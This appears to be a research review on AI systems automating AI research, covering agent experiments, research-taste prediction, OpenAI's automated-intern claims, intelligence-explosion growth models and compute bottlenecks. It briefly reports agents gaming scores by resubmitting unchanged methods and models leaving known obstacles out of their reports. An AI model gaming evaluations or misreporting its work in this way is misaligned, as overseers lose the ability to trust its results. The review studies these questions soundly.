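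Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them. The agents got feedback after every attempt and had about 150 scored methods to choose from, compared with about four human ideas per fault. Luck usually inflates the highest of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score was typically off by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The comparison therefore shows the value of many attempts with feedback, but is weak evidence on whether an agent's first idea is better than a person's.

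A second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the agents need human ideas. The agents started from one of the human proposals in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups scored about the same. This suggests that on problems with a good measure of success, a human starting idea adds little to what the agents find in the literature.

The agents' methods were mostly recombinations of existing ones. For each fault, the agents converged on an approach that was already dominant in the literature. When correcting the tendency to agree with users, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. A language model rated the human ideas no more novel, giving them 36 and 41 points out of 100 for two faults, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' best methods. When the researchers made the agents discard any method that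 wasn't novel enough, the agents' ratings rose to 64 and 66. The more novel methods scored at least as well on the main tests, but in simulated conversations one did much better than the earlier method for the same fault and the other did worse.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of AI capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought Opus to 65% on simulated tests of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet clearly improved a successor's behaviour, but a better-behaved model isn't necessarily better at research, so the gain may not carry over to the next round.

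The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They expect progress to slow on faults that only show up in tasks lasting days, because each attempt would take far longer to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse problem where no good measure exists: research can look convincing while containing errors that both people and agents miss.

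### Predicting which idea will work

An agent that had to choose its own questions would need research taste. One part of taste is predicting which ideas will work before anyone tests them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for making a model reason better, and asked a language model which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. To prevent the model from remembering the answer, they included in every test pair at least one idea that appeared after its training data ended.

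Without special training, frontier models of the time scored close to chance, and GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs of ideas right. A prediction counted as wrong if it changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, its accuracy rose to 77% on 1,585 new pairs.

Human experts found the task hard too. Groups of five experts voted on each of 45 pairs about language models and were right 48.9% of the time, while the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. The best experts, one per topic, whom the researchers picked after seeing the results, were together right 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the system got only seven more right than the groups and two more than the best experts.

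The system might have relied on superficial clues, such as a preference for complicated methods. Wen and colleagues used a language model to come up with 289 possible clues. The system was right 81.3% of the time on average when a clue pointed to the right idea, and 68.5% when it didn't. So the clues may have helped, but they explain only part of its success.

The most demanding test used unpublished ideas. For an earlier study, AI agents and human experts had proposed new ways of prompting language models, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system had to predict whether each new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. We would also need to know how often the new ideas won, because if they usually lost, a system that always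 predicted a loss would score well without being able to judge ideas.

Even modest accuracy would be useful when each idea takes 103 hours to test. Suppose a lab can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs. It would test the better idea about 50 times if it chose at random, and about 64 times if it used a predictor that is right 64% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models with this kind of training match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas. It did not show how much such a model would help people or agents looking for ideas.

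These results make it harder to argue that research taste is beyond language models, since a model learned some of it from records of past experiments. But the models compared two finished ideas on a benchmark someone else had chosen. They didn't have to come up with the ideas or decide whether the benchmark measured anything important.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

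People often direct agents by stepping in while they work. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning.

OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these rates are well below what forecasts based on benchmarks had led people to expect.

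OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of both, its success rate is 50%. If they switch to four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 68%, even though the agent has not improved.

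Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report, taken from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are single tasks and others are broad categories.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
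| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The low figures for launching training runs and writing code seem to conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents did all the engineering. But those agents wrote new code for small experiments, whereas OpenAI's agents have to work with large existing systems where a mistake may affect other people's work. The conference papers also took six days, so the agents had plenty of time to fix their errors.

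The update also describes where the ideas for new models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited all the central ideas to people, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking, but one had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for long.

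Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the latest models had meaningful design input from AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's pre-training progress accelerated sharply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

### The "High" rating

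OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6.2 models, the safety report released with them, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in AI self-improvement. According to the passage, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach this level, and Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released to the public. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High.

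The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, is for models that can fully automate AI research. A High rating therefore doesn't imply that the model can develop its successor alone, or that progress will keep accelerating.

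In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. This measures what researchers prefer, and they may prefer an agent that is available day and night and can work on several tasks at once to a colleague with better judgement.

According to the system card, both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who relies on such a report may believe a result that the agent had reason to doubt, so delegating the work makes the result harder to judge.

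### What kind of failure this is

Models now do most of the engineering for small experiments, and they can often monitor a training run without help. They can also design experiments and analyse results, but reliably only when people have given them a clear question and a good metric. People still choose most of the questions and decide which results to believe.

Few of the recorded failures look like failures to extrapolate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have used larger data sets, gone back to an abandoned hypothesis or spent the rest of their budget. These are standard research practices that surely appear many times in the models' training data. The agents' own reviewer pointed out the main faults, but the agents lacked the judgement to see that these objections mattered more than the minor ones and called for a new start.

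Unreliability explains other failures. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time. A person who corrects a single wrong step can save the rest of the work. Agents can therefore be good at every part of a familiar job and still need help with many long tasks, as they do at OpenAI.

After their first hypotheses seemed to fail, the agents didn't find a new idea, which may have been a failure to extrapolate. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their co-authors think the agents had become locked into an early conclusion. It's unclear from the runs which explanation is right, because the agents tested their first ideas too weakly to show whether they needed a new one.

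Week-long projects may also be unfamiliar to agents. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from human text, in which nobody revises a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If so, poor judgement is partly a failure to extrapolate from how people work to how agents work, and practice on long projects could correct it. Such practice is slow and hard to score. But training raised GPT-4.1's score at comparing ideas from 52% to 77%, so it can improve at least one kind of research judgement when there is a record of what worked. Every lab that runs thousands of experiments is building such a record.

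## Growth models of AI improving AI

AI models that improve their successors can start an intelligence explosion only if each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of finding the next one. People first argued about this condition using examples from history. Economists later expressed it as an equation, which lets researchers compare it with data on AI progress.

### Arguments from history

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that self-improving systems are all around us and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, and science produces better tools for science. Yet physics, in his view, achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributed this to bottlenecks, because when one part of a system improves, the other parts hold it back. As knowledge grows, for example, scientists need longer training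 and each covers a narrower field.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He also argued that the pace of human civilisation does not limit machines, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. He agreed that recent science has progressed roughly linearly, but blamed human institutions. He claimed only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that he had made the whole case for one.

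Part of this disagreement is about how to measure progress. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chollet looked at discoveries and Yudkowsky at economic output, and neither is clearly the right measure of how fast science improves.

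Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times because of bottlenecks. That could still be enough for an explosion if problems get harder slowly.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad collects evidence that new ideas quickly become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put in ever more people and money as research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

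Thorstad also warns against assuming that a period of rapid growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. He concludes that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence for it.

The chip example shows that falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion, which needs only each advance to add more research effort than the next one requires. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort had to rise about eighteen-fold to keep up this pace, which is roughly four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of capacity. If the chips themselves had done the research, so that effort grew in step with capacity,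 this would have been far more than enough for progress to accelerate.

### The growth equation

The models that make this comparison precise build on a 1995 theory of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a lab gets from each chip, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually at most 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Yudkowsky's guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is about 50. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces.

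When people do the research, R doesn't depend on S, so growth slows down unless the lab keeps hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S then doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R is proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

S^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if the *returns parameter* r = λ/β is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the cumulative effort multiplies S by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The lab then has about 2.3 times as much AI research effort, which is more than it needs for the next doubling.

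The table shows how many months each doubling of software takes if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. In the last column, r is 1.5 for the first five doublings and 0.5 afterwards.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.5, then 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 18.2 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 | 3.0 |
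| 6th | 6.0 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| 7th | 5.2 | 27.6 | 4.2 |
| 8th | 4.5 | 31.7 | 6.0 |

When r is 0.8, every model still improves its successor, but progress keeps slowing. The last column shows a weak explosion. The fifth, sixth and seventh doublings together take about ten months, compared with three years at the starting rate. After that r is below 1, and by the tenth, a doubling takes 12 months again.

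In the column for r = 1.2, growth accelerates slowly, and it takes more than five years before software doubles three times within a year. If r fell below 1 after the first four doublings, the doubling time would never drop much below eight months, and the speed-up would be modest. A weak explosion requires r to be well above 1 or to stay above 1 for a long time.

The speed also depends on β. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 implies a λ of 1.2, which is higher than the usual assumption allows. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the second and third doublings take 11.2 and 10.4 months, so the acceleration is half as strong as when β is 1.

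Full automation might also cause a single jump in the speed of progress at the start, because a lab could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. Suppose this cut the doubling time from 12 months to 4. Even with r at 0.8, the first three doublings would take only 14 months, so the lab would make several years of progress in little more than one. The acceleration would not sustain itself, however, because each doubling would take longer than the one before.

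### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. If software triples while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

For Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research inputs had grown, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. A later Forethought report by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, where there are longer records. Other estimates come from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied chess programs, and from Ho and Whitfill. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists them side by side:

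| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which gives some support to an explosion after full automation, but the ranges are wide enough to include both slowing and accelerating growth. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling takes 18 months if r is 0.4 and 2 months if r is 3.6.

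All these figures also come from a time when people did the research and labs kept buying more chips. Applying them to AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips is itself an extrapolation, and economists disagree about whether fixed computing power would hold the research back.

### Why growth may never become vertical

With r fixed at 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into less than eight years, and the curve of S becomes vertical, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. In the usual growth equation, any growth faster than exponential eventually becomes vertical.

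Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. But AI improves in rounds, because a lab has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If this time has a lower limit above zero, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so growth can't become vertical.

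Suppose each round of self-improvement takes six months and adds the square of the current capability level. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two years, more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability becomes infinite after three months.

Growth can become vertical only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. In an example Ord takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers design the chips they run on. They take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If generations shorten in this way, adding the same small amount each time is enough for growth to become vertical.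 But if they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), their total length grows without limit, and the curve never becomes vertical.

Ord considers it very unlikely that labs can cut the generation time to nearly zero. Some loops are extremely short, such as an agent rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. He therefore thinks an explosion would normally take the form of growth that is faster than exponential but never vertical.

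A weak intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential at its old rate. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential at a new, faster rate. Finally, it levels off near some limit, which could be the best that neural networks can do, a lack of training data, or a flaw in the AI that started the process.

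Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. If each generation takes at least that long and is twice as efficient as the last, software efficiency can double at most four times a year. A lab that started with one doubling a year could then make up to four years of progress, at its original pace, every year until it reached a limit. Larger gains per generation would raise this rough estimate.

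It also means that early data can't show what kind of explosion is under way. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would predict a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would always remain finite. Ord suggests that governments could require labs to report their generation times, because these limit how explosive growth can become.

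A vertical curve may also be less impressive than it looks. The average time between a system's mistakes on a certain kind of task becomes infinite just because its success rate has risen to 100%.

### How strong the feedback is now

The equation for r assumes that AI already does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question closer to the present: is the feedback from today's models, which work alongside people, strong enough to sustain acceleration? They break the feedback into three links and multiply their strengths:

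1. how much software improves when research effort rises,
2. how much capability rises when software improves,
3. how much research effort rises when capability rises.

In these models, each strength is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the elasticities is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

The first link is the historical value of r, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On this scale, the second link has a strength of about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

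They know least about the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be for the three links to multiply to 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 = 1, each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

With these numbers, doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about 50%. It would have to double to sustain the acceleration. The product of the three links is about 0.6, so a 1% improvement made by people leads to another 0.6%, then 0.35% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. This feedback makes human research much more valuable, but progress would still slow down if the lab stopped adding people and chips.

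A different choice of data reverses the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate, covering all stages of training, that software efficiency rises tenfold each year. If research inputs still triple, the first link has a strength of 2.1 instead of 1. Each point on the index then has to add only about 7%, less than the estimated 9%. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the first link is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

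In their note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calculation "very loose", present it as a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper adds that the third link seems to be getting stronger, so feedback that is too weak today could pass the threshold later.

The paper also describes a possible "growth spurt", in which the feedback passes the threshold for a while and then weakens. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces the computing power that process needs to a tenth, training as a whole still needs 55% of the original amount, and if AI reduces it to a hundredth, training still needs 50.5%. Overall efficiency cannot more than double unless AI improves the other process too.

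A natural ceiling has the same effect, because code that experts have already optimised, like the Gemini kernel, leaves little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new network designs. This would be a weak explosion in which AI uses up the easily scored improvements, after which further gains depend on progress on the rest.

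They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which models keep getting better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up their own development, but improve more slowly at work that matters to the rest of the economy. Progress would be explosive by the lab's own measures, but people outside the lab would see much less change.

Over longer periods, there is also a financial feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with feedback between fields of research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, so we can learn little from it about AI models that still depend on people.

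### Efficiency and capability

In the simple growth equation, research effort is a single number, so enough poor research can replace any amount of good research. To illustrate the problem, Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one.

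Tadepalli's model separates two ways AI can improve. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. All of these tasks are necessary for research, so progress on some can only partly make up for a lack of progress on others.

The table shows total research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone. It uses Tadepalli's formula and central assumption about how well tasks can replace each other.

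| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies 10 times the human work | AI supplies 100 times the human work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 |

If only efficiency improves, output in the first row rises from 4.3 to 5.5 when the amount of AI work grows tenfold. It cannot exceed 5.9, because people still have to do half of the tasks. If only capability improves, output in the first column rises from 4.3 to 11 and then stops rising, because the lab has to spread the same amount of AI work over more tasks. Output reaches 68 only when both improve.

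A self-sustaining explosion therefore needs a returns parameter above 1 in each of the two channels, and the lower parameter determines long-run growth. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly AI becomes cheaper at a fixed level of performance, and finds an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an efficiency parameter of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

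Tadepalli measures capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The capability parameter is 3.45 after Tadepalli removes the part of the trend that comes from more computing power.

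To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both parameters above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs, so, as Tadepalli points out, it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The finding that efficiency is the weaker channel in 80% of runs is more robust. The rate of efficiency progress also matters more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Researchers disagree most about this input. One estimate is that AI becomes about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance, while another, which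 counts only training improvements that help equally at every scale, is about 9% a year.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because METR chose its 96 tasks for a test rather than sampling them from a lab's work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did well at engineering but badly at deciding how to spend six days, and a task's length doesn't capture that difference. If real research contains many more long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon might let AI take over only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of Tadepalli's range. The capability parameter would still be about 1.4, but it would fall to about 0.5 if progress on one task also couldn't make up for a lack of progress on another.

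The model leaves out the computing power that labs need for experiments. It also counts better research taste only as a gain in efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion that starts because AI chooses research directions better than any person.

An efficiency parameter of 1.07 would also make the explosion very slow. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, it would take 14 years before software doubled three times in a year. By then software would be several million times more efficient, and it would probably reach some limit first. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly argues that, in the whole economy, an explosion that only just passes the threshold may take decades to show up in output.

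Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that feedback is still too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback at today's level of automation, while Tadepalli projects where the trends lead if AI keeps taking over more of the research. The acceleration stops if AI stops taking over more of it, and the dispute about interpolation bears on whether that will happen. Suppose current models can learn only the research tasks that recombine known methods. If these tasks make up half of the work, even unlimited AI effort raises research output to only 2 to 6 times the human level, depending on how well tasks can replace each other. If they make up 90%, the limit is between 10 and about 370 times.

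Because extra effort has diminishing returns, progress speeds up less than research output does. With λ at 0.6, doubling output makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at first, and a tenfold rise makes it about 4 times as fast. Models that never learn to do the last tenth of AI research could therefore produce several years of progress in one year, if they become efficient enough and the lab has the computing power to test their ideas.

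## Limits set by computing power and other inputs

Even a lab with a million AIs doing research would need chips to test their ideas. Finding a better training method usually means training models to see what works. The AIs also run on chips, so running more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) is based on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace every employee, giving a company 900 times as much research labour. Forethought concluded from the interviews that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

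### How well labour can replace experiments

Economists describe this problem with a production function:

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ).

R is the research effort in the growth equation, L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), expresses the same thing. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising lab uses about σ% more computing power per researcher.

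If α is 0.5, ρ is −1 and K stays at 1, the formula simplifies to R = 2L/(L + 1). One unit of labour then gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.82 and a hundred give 1.98. Even unlimited labour would only double output, because K limits how many ideas the researchers can test. If ρ is 0.5 instead, a hundred units of labour give an output of about 30, and output has no upper limit as labour grows.

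| ρ | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy that range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4. But the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in these studies, so applying their estimates to a 900-fold increase in labour is a long extrapolation. The paper puts ρ for AI research most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of chips would have little effect early in an explosion but a large effect later.

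Progress can also stop accelerating long before it reaches the limit in the table. If ρ is 0 and the chips are fixed, doubling the efficiency of software doubles L but multiplies R by only 2^α. Acceleration then requires α × r, rather than r alone, to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing power, which makes α, the weight of labour, one-third. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, so α × r is 0.63. Automating research would then cause at most a single jump in the speed of progress.

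### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies should therefore have used far more of it per employee if it can replace researchers, but only slightly more if they need both in fixed proportions.

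In the first version of the model, which counts computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is 2.58. At that value, each can easily replace the other, so a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Suppose a lab has enough research computing for ten such experiments. If its largest model comes to need ten times as much computing to train and its research computing grows only fivefold, it can run five. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies did not replace them with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion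 would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have started one without AI.

Whitfill and Wu leave the question open because they don't know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer. They had no figures for research computing at each company. A press report said OpenAI spent one-third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second version is about how companies respond to the price of these experiments. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

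The ratio itself is doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. However, a ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not affect either estimate of σ.

The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. With a different calculation, σ falls to 0.89, just below 1, so output has a limit again. With α at 0.5, that limit is about 300 times the original output, far more than a weak explosion would reach. How far σ is below 1 therefore matters more for a weak explosion than whether it is below 1.

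Some forecasts assume an answer to whether limited computing power would prevent a software explosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, treats computing power for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software explosion.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. L and K in the production function then both double, so R doubles whatever ρ is. Acceleration again requires only that r is above 1.

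This reply fails if labs have to experiment on models close in size to their largest ones. A lab that uses every efficiency gain to train a better leading model can't run more experiments at that scale than before. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, where σ is zero, but weaker evidence against a milder one, because labs also hired many more researchers during those years, which may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

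Labs can also learn from small models. If results carry over from models that need a thousandth of the computing power, a lab can run a thousand small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ratio like this does not change whether an explosion happens. To sustain the acceleration, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to the large models.

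Some small-scale results do carry over to larger models. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, invented a training method called Muon that many developers have since adopted for other models (METR, July 2026). This one success doesn't show how many of the contest's other methods fail on large models. METR adds that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether some changes to pre-training help a leading model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the evidence on computing power "mixed" for much the same reason.

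Better researchers can get more out of each experiment. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models work on the NanoGPT speedrun. Training runs that use the same method but different random starting points give slightly different results, so detecting a small improvement usually takes many runs. Several models found they could reduce this noise by starting the two methods they were comparing from the same point. If the noise falls to a third, only a ninth as many runs are needed.

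Prime Intellect also compared the models at equal budgets, measured in time, experiments or the amount of text they produced. Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 led on every measure. The results varied a lot from run to run, but they suggest that a more capable model can partly make up for a lack of chips. Economists' usual estimates of ρ leave this out because they count workers without adjusting for skill. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

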